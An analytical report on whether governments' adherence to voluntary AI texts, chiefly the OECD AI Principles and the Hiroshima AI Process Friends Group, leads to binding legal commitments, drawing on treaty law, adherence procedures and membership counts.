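# Non-member adherence to AI principles as a path to binding commitments

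## What adherence is and what would count as a binding commitment

Non-member adherence means that a government joins a voluntary international text on artificial intelligence (AI) that other governments wrote. It has spread since 2019, and companies now similarly join safety promises that other companies made first. Joining creates no legal duty, and people disagree about whether it makes a later one more likely. Some see it as a first step towards law, while others think it requires so little that outsiders can infer almost nothing from it.

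The oldest of the three most important texts is the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body with 38 member countries. The OECD adopted them on 22 May 2019 as its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and revised them in 2023 and 2024. The Recommendation is not binding, and any non-member may adhere to it. A country that has accepted it, member or not, is called an Adherent.

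In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both are non-binding (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Countries outside the G7 can join the process's Friends Group, a voluntary group of supporters that dates from 2024.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come from the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted in May 2024. Each AI developer that joins promises, among other things, to publish a frontier safety framework that describes the severe risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. These promises are also voluntary.

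### Five words for joining

Reports on these texts use treaty vocabulary loosely. When Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania became the first non-members to accept the OECD principles, AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) said they had "signed up", while Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* said they "endorsed" the text. When Saudi Arabia did the same six years later, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) said it had "joined" the Recommendation and was one of ten non-members to "adopt" it. These words all describe the same kind of act, and some suggest a legal effect it does not have.

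The rules on legal effect are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which largely wrote down customary law that already applied between states. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Whether a document is a treaty therefore depends on whether the states meant to create obligations under international law, not on its title.

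| Act | What the government does | What changes in law |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Tells the OECD formally that it accepts a Recommendation it did not adopt as a member | Nothing; the government makes a political commitment |
| Endorsement | Declares support for a text, for example at a summit | Nothing, if the text is not a treaty |
| Signature | Signs a treaty through an authorised representative | Usually an interim duty not to undermine the treaty; full consent only if the treaty or the negotiating states so provide |
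| Ratification | Confirms a treaty it has signed, normally by depositing a document | The state consents to be bound |
| Accession | Consents to a treaty it has not signed, where the treaty or its parties allow this | The same as ratification |

Signature causes the most confusion. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that the period between signing and ratifying a treaty gives governments time to seek approval at home and pass the legislation the treaty needs. During that period, Article 18 of the Convention requires a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Signing a treaty therefore has a small legal effect even if the state never ratifies it. Article 18 applies only to treaties, so signing a political declaration has no such effect.

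Article 26 imposes the full duty: every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. The duty applies only if the state has consented to the treaty and the treaty has entered into force for that state. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform.

States could agree that a letter of adherence binds its sender. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lists the ways a state can consent to a treaty, does not mention adherence, but it allows "any other means if so agreed". Adherence to the AI Recommendation creates no legal duty because of the kind of instrument the Recommendation is, which is defined in the OECD's own rules.

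### What the OECD can and cannot make binding

Article 5 of the OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), gives the organisation three powers. It can take decisions, which bind all members unless they provide otherwise. It can make recommendations to members. It can enter into agreements with members, non-member states and other international organisations. Even a decision does not bind a member until that member has completed its own constitutional procedures.

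Today the OECD sorts its legal instruments into five categories:

- Decisions bind every member that did not abstain when the Council, the OECD's governing body, adopted them.
- Recommendations have no legal force. They carry a political commitment and "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement them".
- Substantive Outcome Documents come from the countries listed in them, usually at a ministerial meeting, and tend to set out general principles or long-term goals.
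- International Agreements bind their parties.
- A residual category holds arrangements, understandings and a few other types.

The AI text is a Recommendation, so it is not legally binding, and its wording also commits adherents to little. They should "consider" long-term public investment in research and "review and adapt, as appropriate," the rules that apply to AI. The second clause is the closest thing in the text to a call for legislation, and its stated aim is to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI. A government could comply by reviewing its rules and leaving them unchanged, so it would be hard to define a breach, let alone decide what should follow from one.

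The OECD also uses the word adherence for instruments that do bind, and its *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) describes what several of them require. A country that adheres to the organisation's declaration on international investment must also accept thirteen related acts, four of which are legally binding Decisions. Among other things, it must set up a working office, called a National Contact Point, under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Adhering to the codes on the free movement of capital typically means changing domestic legislation. By contrast, the same document describes adherence to a Recommendation on internet policy as involving "no substantive review process". It also treats endorsement of the G20/OECD corporate governance principles as equivalent to adherence, so even official usage does not clearly separate the two words.

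The Framework shows that before a country can accede to the Anti-Bribery Convention, which is a treaty, a working group of existing members examines its laws and often asks it to amend them. Even if the laws are suitable, the group can refuse if it sees no mutual interest in admitting the country. Much of the burden of joining a binding instrument comes before a country joins. The AI Recommendation has a far lighter joining procedure, so any burden would have to come afterwards, and whether it does is an empirical question.

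### What a joiner might accept later

A binding commitment is a duty under a treaty in force or under domestic law, and breaching it has legal consequences. Neither a second voluntary text nor a national AI strategy, however detailed, counts as one. Membership of an organisation needs separate treatment because it brings legal duties that may have little to do with AI.

The obvious candidate for a treaty duty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. According to Natorski, its members drafted the text with observers such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and with six other non-members: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Three of those six had also been among the first countries outside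 the OECD to accept the OECD principles. This overlap hints at a link between adherence and treaty-making, but helping to draft a treaty does not bind a state to it. A state is fully bound only once it has ratified or acceded to the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. It then owes the duty to the other parties, even if its government changes.

A statute, by contrast, binds companies and public bodies within a country's jurisdiction, a regulator or court can enforce it, and the same legislature can repeal it without asking any other country. According to the law firm White & Case, regulators enforce the EU AI Act and American state laws on AI, but the OECD, UN and G7 principles impose no legal obligations on companies. In the firm's view, those principles have not made national rules more consistent in practice.

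Counting statutes can also mislead, because a country can have binding AI rules for reasons unrelated to adherence. An Austrian Federal Chancellery list of non-members that had adhered by December 2023 includes Malta and Romania. Both are in the European Union, so the EU AI Act would apply to them even if they had never adhered to the OECD's principles. They therefore provide almost no evidence on whether adherence leads to law.

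Membership carries the broadest and least specific of the possible obligations. A country becomes a full OECD member through accession, a reviewed process that requires a unanimous invitation from the existing members and takes effect when the country deposits its instrument of accession. Latvia's accession statement, reproduced in the legal database Likumi.lv, records that by this deposit Latvia assumed "all obligations of membership", including the organisation's existing decisions. Before accession, a candidate assesses itself against all of the OECD's legal instruments, and specialist committees then examine it over several years, according to Business at OECD's *Accession to the OECD*. Thailand is now at this stage and hopes to join by 2028, as the Thai government's *Thailand Accelerates OECD Membership Bid, Uses AI to Align Laws and Economy* reports.

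Yet full membership does not turn the AI Recommendation into law, because a new member is bound by the Decisions but not by the Recommendations. Joining a newer body may not create binding rules on AI either. MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026) reports that Indonesia signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026. An agreement of this kind can commit a state to an organisation's rules without setting any rules for AI developers. Membership should therefore count as a binding commitment on AI only where it imposes a specific duty about AI.

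### Why the Seoul commitments are different in kind

Treaty terms do not fit the Seoul commitments because companies made them, and the Vienna Convention applies to treaties between states. A company cannot ratify or accede to such a treaty, and a pledge does not become one however many companies sign it. For a developer, a binding commitment has to come from domestic law or, in the European Union, from EU law.

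"Later acceptance" means something different for companies than for governments. A government chooses to be bound when it ratifies a treaty, but a legislature can bind companies without their consent, including firms that never signed anything. So the more useful question about the Seoul promises is whether lawmakers made them compulsory, perhaps because the largest developers had already said publicly that they could keep them. Whether an individual signatory became more willing to accept regulation matters less.

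The Hiroshima Process falls between the two cases. Governments join the Friends Group, but the code of conduct they support is addressed to developers. The Reporting Framework, an OECD-run questionnaire on how organisations apply that code, is also meant for developers. A country can therefore join without taking on any of the conduct the code describes. The G7 governments also gave themselves flexibility, since the Hiroshima texts allow each jurisdiction to implement them in its own way.

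### Two claims that can fail

Soft adherence here means joining any of these voluntary texts, whether by OECD adherence, Friends Group membership or company pledge. Neither of the two accounts of what it does can be wrong if stated loosely. For example, joining can be said to have "paved the way" if an Adherent passes an AI law, and the process can be said to "take time" if it doesn't. To be usable, an account has to specify what evidence would count against it.

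The path claim is that joining raises the chance of later binding obligations above what it would otherwise have been. Write B for the event that a government accepts a binding commitment on AI within some fixed period. The claim is then

P(B if the government joins) > P(B if the same government stays out).

Both sides of the inequality concern the same government, and only one can be observed, so counting the Adherents that later legislated does not test the claim by itself. The claim fails if Adherents take on binding rules no more often than otherwise similar governments that did not adhere. In a single case, it fails if the government would have accepted the same duty without adhering. The test also needs a fixed period, because otherwise a defender of the claim can always ask for more time. More than seven years have passed since the first non-members accepted the OECD principles, which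 is long enough for at least a first look, whereas the Friends Group is under three years old.

The cheap-signal claim is that joining neither changes conduct nor reveals intentions. It has two parts, and it fails if either part is false. If joining leads a ministry to do something that it would not have done otherwise, even something well short of legislation, the first part is false. The second part is false if joining helps outsiders tell governments that mean to regulate AI from governments that do not. In symbols, the second part requires

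P(sincere, given that the government joined) = P(sincere).

The claims cannot both be true, because accepting a legal duty is itself a change in conduct, but both can be false, as the example of a hypothetical country shows.

Suppose the government of Maravia has already drafted an AI statute and has the votes to pass it. It adheres to the OECD Recommendation in March, and parliament passes the statute in October as planned. Adherence had no effect on the law, so the claim that adherence leads to binding commitments is false for Maravia. Suppose also that Maravia is one of twenty governments that look alike from outside. Ten are sincere and will legislate whatever happens, and the other ten never will. Eight of the sincere governments join, including Maravia, but only two of the insincere ones do, perhaps because the rest want to avoid awkward questions later. Before anyone joined, an observer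 would have put the chance that Maravia was sincere at 50%. After it joins, the chance is 80%, because eight of the ten joiners are sincere. Joining is therefore evidence of sincerity, so the claim that adherence is an uninformative signal is also false.

With the same numbers, the claim that adherence is a path to binding commitments can easily look true. Eight of the ten joiners pass a law, compared with two of the ten that stayed out. Joining caused none of this 60-percentage-point gap. It is a selection effect, because the joiners differed from the others before they joined.

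Colombia and Costa Rica adhered to the OECD's AI principles as non-members in 2019 and are now full members of the OECD, with the legal obligations that membership brings. The wish for membership may well have encouraged them to adhere, rather than adherence leading to membership. The OECD had listed both countries as already in accession in 2017, two years before the principles existed, and candidates have to measure themselves against the organisation's instruments.

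## How non-members adhere to the OECD AI Principles

Adhering to an OECD Recommendation takes little more than a letter. In its 2017 membership framework, the OECD described the procedure for three non-binding Recommendations, on internet policy making, corporate governance and official statistics. The steps are the same for each:

1. The government writes to the OECD's Secretary-General and clearly expresses its will to adhere.
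2. The committee in charge of the Recommendation receives notice of the request, at a meeting or in writing.
3. The OECD's staff pass the request to the External Relations Committee, where member countries usually have 15 days to object in writing.
4. If none objects, the Secretary-General sends the government a letter confirming that it has adhered.

Members do not vote, and none has to speak in favour. The framework does not list grounds for objecting. Since nobody reviews the applicant's policies at this stage, an objection would probably have more to do with a member's relations with the applicant than with how the applicant governs the internet or its statistics office.

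The AI Recommendation has no adherence procedure of its own. In clause VII, the OECD Council only invites non-Adherents to "take due account of, and adhere to" the text, which is nearly the same invitation as in the internet Recommendation. The same committee, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in 2017 and now the Digital Policy Committee, is in charge of both. The four steps therefore very probably apply to AI as well, but this is an inference from a similar instrument, and the framework is two years older than the AI principles.

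The OECD can choose to add a check before a non-member adheres to a Recommendation. Argentina had to undergo a preliminary assessment of its statistical system before it could adhere to the statistics Recommendation. The OECD could in principle add a similar check for AI, for example by asking an applicant which ministry is responsible for AI policy and what rules already apply.

The European Union's adherence in 2024 suggests that adhering requires little domestic work. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the timetable. On 19 April, the European Commission told the member states that it intended to declare the EU's adherence only two weeks later, at the OECD's ministerial meeting on 2 and 3 May. On 23 April, a working party of national officials examined the text and expressed no reservations about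 its substance or the procedure. The same day, the Council's staff proposed that ministers approve the step as an "A" item, which needs no debate. The only condition was that the OECD's Secretariat accept a declaration from the Commission on the Union's behalf.

### How joining the Anti-Bribery Convention differs

Joining the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, a treaty against bribing foreign officials, takes much longer than adhering to the AI Principles because a working group of existing members first examines the candidate's laws. The 2017 framework gives the full procedure.

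| | Recommendation on internet policy making | Anti-Bribery Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | A treaty that binds its parties |
| Preliminary test | None | "Mutual interest", a foreign bribery offence, liability for companies, and no tax deduction for bribes |
| Full review | None | Size and trade of the economy, sanctions and enforcement capacity, willingness to take part in the working group |
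| Who can stop it | Any member that objects, usually within 15 days | Any member of the working group, which decides by consensus; the OECD Council must also agree |
| What the country promises | To adhere | To accede as soon as possible, join in all the group's activities, help pay for them, and adhere to other listed instruments |
| Final step | A confirming letter | Deposit of an instrument of accession; the treaty enters into force for the country on the sixtieth day after that |

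Only candidates that pass the preliminary test get a full review. In that review, the group looks at figures such as the candidate's outward investment, its trade with countries that have high perceived levels of corruption, and the share of its companies in industries prone to foreign bribery, such as mining and defence. These figures help the members judge whether the country's participation would serve a mutual interest. The Recommendation procedure has no equivalent, so a country with no AI developers can adhere to the AI principles as easily as one with several, and the OECD doesn't need to consider what difference its participation would make.

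Outsiders can tell from the list of parties to the Convention that other governments have inspected each country's criminal law, whereas the list of AI Adherents shows which governments wanted to be on it and met no objection.

### Who has joined, and when

Six non-members adhered on the day the OECD adopted the principles, alongside its 36 members at the time. The dates of later adherences are less precise, but the published totals help narrow them down.

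| Date | New Adherents | Total after joining |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 36 OECD members, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania | 42 |
| Between May 2019 and July 2021 | Egypt (in 2021), Malta, Singapore and Ukraine | 46 |
| May 2024 | European Union | 47 |
| June 2025 | Saudi Arabia | 48 |

An OECD (2024) report to its governing Council names Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine among the eight non-member Adherents as of December 2023. They had probably all joined well before then. According to White & Case's *AI Watch*, 46 governments had adopted the Recommendation by July 2021. Colombia and Costa Rica went from being non-member Adherents to OECD members, but this did not change the total, so the rise from 42 to 46 corresponds to exactly four new countries. If the law firm's count is right, no country joined between July 2021 and the end of 2023.

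Published counts of Adherents appear to differ by one. An undated OECD overview page puts the number at 47. The Saudi Gazette reported in June 2025 that Saudi Arabia was one of ten non-member states to have adopted the text, which would make 48 when added to the OECD's 38 members.

The explanation is very likely the European Union, which takes part in the OECD's work without being a member. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the 2024 revision of the principles, counts "47 jurisdictions, including the European Union". These are the 38 members, the eight non-member countries on the 2023 list and the EU. Adding Saudi Arabia, which appears to be the most recent country to join, brings the total to 48 and the non-members to ten, if the EU counts as a "state". The overview page seems to be out of date by one adherent.

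Eleven non-member countries and the EU have adhered in more than seven years, half of them on the first day. This is slow for a procedure that requires so little. An easy procedure does not by itself make governments want to join, and some of those that stayed out had already backed much the same ideas through the G20. In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its text, G20 leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from it. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa belong to the G20 but have not adhered to the OECD Principles.

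The OECD evidently treats adherence to its AI Principles as separate from the G20's support for them, although it accepts G20 support as enough for its corporate governance principles. Saudi Arabia, a G20 country, adhered separately six years after the Osaka summit. A government that adheres has thus chosen to deal with the OECD, beyond agreeing with the principles.

### What an Adherent owes

The Recommendation addresses Adherents in three places. In clause II, the OECD Council recommends that they "promote and implement" the five general principles, which concern inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. In clause V, it recommends that they carry out five policy recommendations, with special attention to smaller businesses. The policy recommendations cover research funding, data and computing infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international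 cooperation. In clause VI, it invites them to publicize the Recommendation.

Much of the Principles' content concerns the behaviour of people and organisations other than the adhering governments. The detailed passages on transparency and risk management say what "AI actors" should do, meaning the organisations and individuals that play an active part in building, deploying or running AI systems. The Council also addresses these actors directly in clause III. A government that wants to implement the principle on accountability has to decide whether to legislate, publish guidance or only encourage companies.

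Adherents have no individual duty to report. Clause VIII requires the Digital Policy Committee to report to the Council on the Recommendation's progress within five years of its revision and at least every ten years after that. The last revision was on 3 May 2024, so the next report is due by May 2029, and the one after it could come as late as 2039. The original text was stricter, requiring a report after five years and "regularly thereafter".

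Between reports, information comes mainly from a survey of national AI policies. Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact point in each participating country to describe new policies on a form that includes fields for the budget and the target group. The answers go into a public database on the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a website that also carries data on AI research, investment and jobs.

Countries can take part in this survey without adhering to the Recommendation. In January 2024 the database covered 70 jurisdictions, but the Recommendation had only 46 Adherents. The EU had not yet adhered, and neither had at least 23 other participating jurisdictions. These others had supplied 170 of the 1,020 policy initiatives in the database.

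If every Adherent reported, Adherents (counting the EU) averaged roughly 18 initiatives each, and non-Adherents averaged seven. Most Adherents are OECD members, which are generally richer countries with larger administrations and longer experience of filling in the organisation's surveys, so they would probably have reported more policies even without adhering to the Principles.

An Adherent that ignores the Recommendation faces no complaint procedure or penalty, and the text has no provision for removing it from the list. In an update on its standards, the OECD (2025) wrote that the vast majority of its roughly 270 legal instruments in force are not binding. It attributed their high level of implementation to the evidence behind them, their adoption by consensus, and support through toolkits and periodic reviews.

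Part of this explanation fits members better than non-members. A member can block a Recommendation, so its consent means that it could at least tolerate every clause. Egypt and Saudi Arabia accepted a text that others had already settled. They can still use the toolkits, and the OECD can review them, but they may not feel as attached to the text as the countries that negotiated it.

### What the 2024 report to Council found

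The OECD's 2024 report to its Council, the first that the Recommendation required, is the best available evidence of what Adherents have done. The OECD concluded that Adherents were implementing the Recommendation. Its other conclusion, that the Recommendation provided "a significant and useful international reference" for their AI policies, is better supported.

A national AI strategy is a government-wide plan for developing and using AI. Only a few countries had one in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 Adherents (89%) had a strategy, and three more were writing one (96% including these drafts).

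Adherence may not have caused this. The Observatory held more than 50 strategic and government-wide initiatives in all, so strategies spread among other countries too. Some strategies also came before adherence. Egypt's dates from 2019, but according to the OECD, Egypt adhered in 2021, as the first Arab and African country to do so. The 2024 report does not compare adherents with similar countries that did not adhere, so it cannot separate the effect of the principles from a worldwide trend towards AI strategies.

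The OECD also compared the content of the strategies with its principles and found "significant commonalities". This was almost certain because the principles are so broad, and a strategy written without any knowledge of them would probably have shown similar overlap. They include inclusive growth, investment in AI research and training for workers, and it is hard to imagine a national AI strategy that omits all of them.

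A government that adopts a strategy may not carry it out. Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation* summarises a later OECD study of digital government in 36 members and eight candidates for membership. That study found that countries tend to do better at setting strategic direction than at implementation and monitoring. The 2024 report likewise describes mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national AI strategies as still rare.

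Cases in which a government visibly used the text are more persuasive. Korea built the principles into its AI strategy and ethical standards. Denmark and Ireland included them in guidelines for the public sector, and Mexico drew on them for recommendations on personal data. The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. These examples show that officials read the Recommendation and found it useful in drafting their own texts.

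However, they reveal little about non-members. In its account of how Adherents spread the principles at home, the OECD names nine countries that incorporated, cited or aligned with them, all of which are OECD members: Italy, Korea, Türkiye, Lithuania, Japan, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico and the United Kingdom. The report mentions non-members elsewhere, such as Brazil, which has a committee to oversee its AI strategy, and Egypt, which has a National Council for AI. But the OECD presents these bodies as examples of how governments organise AI policy and does not trace them to the Recommendation.

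Nearly all of this information comes from the governments themselves, whose officials enter their own policies in the database and have an obvious incentive to list everything that might count. The OECD then took the number of initiatives as proof of the Adherents' "commitment and continuing efforts". But a funding programme that a science ministry had planned for years would add as much to that number as a reform prompted by the principles.

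The report also draws on a questionnaire that the OECD sent to delegates in its Working Party on AI Governance in December 2023. The OECD says that most Adherents reported positive outcomes from adhering and a few were neutral, but does not say how many answered this question. It does give the number of respondents for the questionnaire's charts. Seventeen respondents chose the top opportunities that generative AI offers their country, and only seven chose the top risks.

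Only seven of the 46 Adherents at the time answered, or about 15%. The OECD nevertheless writes that "most Adherents" viewed threats to cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks, although a majority of the seven could be as few as four governments. The charts also provide little information about implementation, because they show opinions about generative AI rather than what Adherents did after adhering.

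The written comments are more useful, partly because they include complaints. Adherents said their main difficulty was turning high-level principles into practical measures. Some lacked technical knowledge or money. Several thought the principles were not enough to deal with the risks of AI and that regulation would also be necessary. Some asked the OECD to set up mechanisms for monitoring and reporting on progress, which suggests they did not consider the twice-yearly survey sufficient. Others wanted help drafting AI policies.

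The favourable verdict is typical of the OECD. In the year to June 2025, its committees reported on eleven other Recommendations, and the OECD's summary called all eleven "successful", although several of the reports described serious shortcomings, such as gaps in how countries assess the environmental impact of projects. The detailed findings can therefore be informative, but a positive overall conclusion would be expected whether or not a Recommendation had changed much.

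In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, a tool for tracking how governments implement the AI Recommendation. Its foreword describes 28 indicators under the five policy recommendations and a comparison "across OECD Member countries". If the coverage stays that way, the index will provide no scores for non-members such as Brazil, Egypt or Singapore.

Individual country reviews could fill the gap. In its review of Egypt, the OECD mapped the country's AI policies, compared them with those of other countries and recommended improvements. Such a review is much closer to an assessment than the survey is. However, it comes after adherence, and the Recommendation does not require Adherents to undergo one.

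### A seat in the Global Partnership on AI

Adherence may also bring a government closer to the bodies where officials discuss AI policy. The most relevant is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which started in June 2020 with the OECD as its host. In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work into what the OECD calls an integrated partnership. The partnership then had 44 member countries: the 38 OECD members, Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The European Union is also a member. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the number of countries to 46.

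Not every country had to adhere to the Principles to join GPAI. India, Senegal and Serbia are members, but they were not among the Adherents in December 2023, and the later totals are too low to include them. Adherence does not guarantee membership either, since Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have adhered but are not listed as GPAI members.

| | In GPAI | Not in GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member Adherents | Argentina, Brazil, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, European Union | Egypt, Peru, Romania, Ukraine |
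| Has not adhered | India, Senegal, Serbia | Most other countries |

Newcomers to GPAI may now face a stricter rule. Both countries that have joined since the merger were already Adherents, and it would make sense for the OECD to expect this of new members, since it describes the partnership's agenda as putting its AI principles into practice. But two cases are not enough to establish a rule, and their timing differs a lot. Saudi Arabia joined GPAI eight months after it adhered, while Malta had been an Adherent for at least four and a half years.

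Joining GPAI gives a country more access than obligations. According to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*, the kingdom can now take part in the GPAI Council at ministerial level, alongside representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. The newsletter describes this as direct influence over international policies and standards. That may overstate the kingdom's influence, since 45 other countries also have a voice, but even a modest say is a plausible reason to adhere. A government might reasonably want to help write the next set of AI principles without planning to make the current ones law.

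### Adherence and OECD membership

Adherence plays a small part in gaining full OECD membership, which is a much larger prize. Before the Council decides whether to open accession talks, the Secretary-General compiles a file on the country. The OECD's 2017 framework specifies its contents. One part covers the country's "state of readiness", with evidence that includes adherence to the Recommendations on internet policy making and official statistics. Another part lists all the OECD legal instruments to which the country has adhered.

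The AI Recommendation did not exist in 2017, so it is not one of the readiness tests in the 2017 framework, but a country's adherence to it would still appear in the file. Under the framework, a government can also show commitment to an instrument by pointing to progress towards adhering, or by showing that its laws and practices already match what the instrument requires. Adhering is the quickest option, at least for a non-binding text.

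Of the six non-members that adhered in 2019, Colombia and Costa Rica have since joined the OECD. The other four (Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania) are among the eight current candidates that Digital Watch lists. None of the five countries that adhered later (Egypt, Malta, Singapore, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia) is a member or on that list.

Several early adherents were dealing with the OECD before the AI principles existed, so adherence probably did not put them on the path to membership. Colombia and Costa Rica were already in accession, and the OECD had been working with Brazil since 2007 "with a view to possible membership". Argentina was dealing with the OECD over the statistics Recommendation at least two years before the AI principles appeared. Six countries, which the framework does not name, had asked in writing to join in the year before it came out. For governments in this position,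 accepting one more OECD text on the day of its launch was an easy way to show goodwill.

A country can also become a candidate without adhering. None of the other four on the list (Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia and Thailand) is a known Adherent to the AI Recommendation.

Once the Council opens talks, it adopts a roadmap for the reviews by specialist committees. Thailand's roadmap dates from July 2024 and involves 25 committees, on subjects from financial markets to regional development, RegFollower reported. According to the OECD's announcement, the reviews help to bring a candidate's "legislation, policy and practices closer to OECD standards". The Digital Policy Committee would be the natural body to examine a candidate's AI policies.

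The Recommendation's loose wording gives the committee little basis for strict demands in such an examination, but the committee has a strong bargaining position. Any member country can block the final invitation, and the Council can suspend the talks at any point, as it did with Russia in 2014. A candidate that has already spent years on the process has good reason to accept a request on AI that goes beyond the Recommendation's wording.

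If that happens, the pressure comes from accession, not adherence, and would apply to Thailand as much as to Brazil, although only Brazil has adhered. If Brazil or Peru changed its AI rules at a committee's request, this would support the claim that adherence leads to binding commitments only to the extent that adherence had helped the country become a candidate. The history above gives little reason to think it did.

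The four 2019 Adherents that became candidates for OECD membership are still waiting to join. None is among the 38 countries on the OECD's 2026 list of members. They are unlikely to join at the same time, since the Council judges each candidate separately and sets no common deadline.

Joining the OECD would not make the AI Recommendation binding on non-member Adherents, and it requires no more of Colombia and Costa Rica now than it did in 2019, before they joined. But their bargaining position is stronger, because as members they sit on the committees they had to satisfy as candidates and can help block a stricter text. To guard against backsliding, the Council can attach reporting requirements to its invitation to join. If it did so for AI, a new member would have to account for its AI policies individually, which the Recommendation has never required of an Adherent.

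## How countries join the Hiroshima Process Friends Group

A government that joins the Hiroshima Process Friends Group promises even less than one that adheres to the OECD's AI Principles. The OECD text at least makes recommendations to governments, whereas Friends Group members only support "the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process", according to *Supporters*, a page about the group's members from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

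The G7 finished its Hiroshima texts in late 2023, under Japan's presidency, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US-based civil society group. On 30 October, G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles for developers of advanced AI and a code of conduct with eleven actions. In December, the G7 added guiding principles for all AI actors, including those that deploy or use AI systems.

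Under the code, developers should look for risks, monitor vulnerabilities after release, report publicly on their systems, share information, set up AI governance and keep their systems secure. They should also make AI-generated content traceable, research safety, apply AI to global challenges, support technical standards and safeguard input data. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* proposes adding guidelines for governments' own use of AI and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

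A country may have to change little when it joins. In its account of joining, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the Hiroshima framework as consistent with the country's existing AI policy and with "other global principles we already support".

### Who decides on admission

Japan's communications ministry announces each new member of the Friends Group by name and date, without mentioning criteria, an application or a vote. The OECD gives its members time to object before a non-member adheres to its AI principles, but there is no sign that Friends Group members get the same chance.

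It is also unclear whether countries apply or wait for an invitation. The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2024) quotes the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, Omar Al Olama, as saying that his country had been "selected", which suggests that somebody chose it. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Japan's Minister of Communications Welcomes Kazakhstan's Participation in the Hiroshima AI Process* reports that the country's participation came up at a meeting between its ambassador and Japan's communications minister. The most likely explanation is that Japan, which founded the group, handles admission through ordinary diplomacy and only requires a country to say it supports the process.

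### From 49 members to 66

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, launched the group on 2 May 2024 at an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris. The table combines the dates in *News & Updates*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, with the ministry's later totals, which include the EU.

| Date | New members | Total after joining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2024 | Founding members | 49 |
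| May to December 2024 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam | 55 |
| March to October 2025 | Egypt, Indonesia and Malaysia | 58 |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | Eight more, including Peru and Switzerland | 66 |

The membership totals help settle two small conflicts between sources. Al Olama spoke of the UAE joining "49 other countries", but the later totals add up only if the UAE was one of the 49. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications dates the country's entry to May 2024, while the Japanese ministry gives 6 September. The totals support the September date, because the October 2025 total would have been 57, not 58, if Cambodia had been a founding member.

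Peru and Switzerland were not on the October 2025 member list, but both sent ministers to the group's meeting in March 2026. Brazil was the only observer there, so Peru and Switzerland must have joined in the meantime. Kazakhstan is probably another of the eight new members. The March count of 66 members appears to be the latest that Japan has published.

The Friends Group gained 17 members in its first two years, whereas the list of OECD Adherents has gained only six since its first day. Joining either is easy, so the difference probably comes from how hard the sponsor recruits. Japan has included the Hiroshima Process in broader offers of cooperation. A plan that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in October 2025 includes closer work through the Friends Group, as well as help with skills and AI projects. The ministry's partnership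 with Central Asia, launched two months later, has a similar clause about the Hiroshima Process.

### Members and absentees

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) lists all 57 countries that belonged in October 2025. Of these, 37 were OECD members, which was every OECD country except Switzerland. The other 20 were outside both the G7 and the OECD:

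- In Asia: Brunei, Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam.
- In Europe: Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, Romania and Serbia.
- In Africa, the Middle East and Latin America: Argentina, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

Only five of the 20 (Argentina, Egypt, Malta, Romania and Singapore) had also adhered to the OECD's AI Principles. The group has therefore brought in governments that had not, especially in Southeast Asia.

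Large states missing from the October list included Brazil, China, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Brazil and Saudi Arabia are OECD Adherents, so support for one voluntary text does not reliably lead to support for the next.

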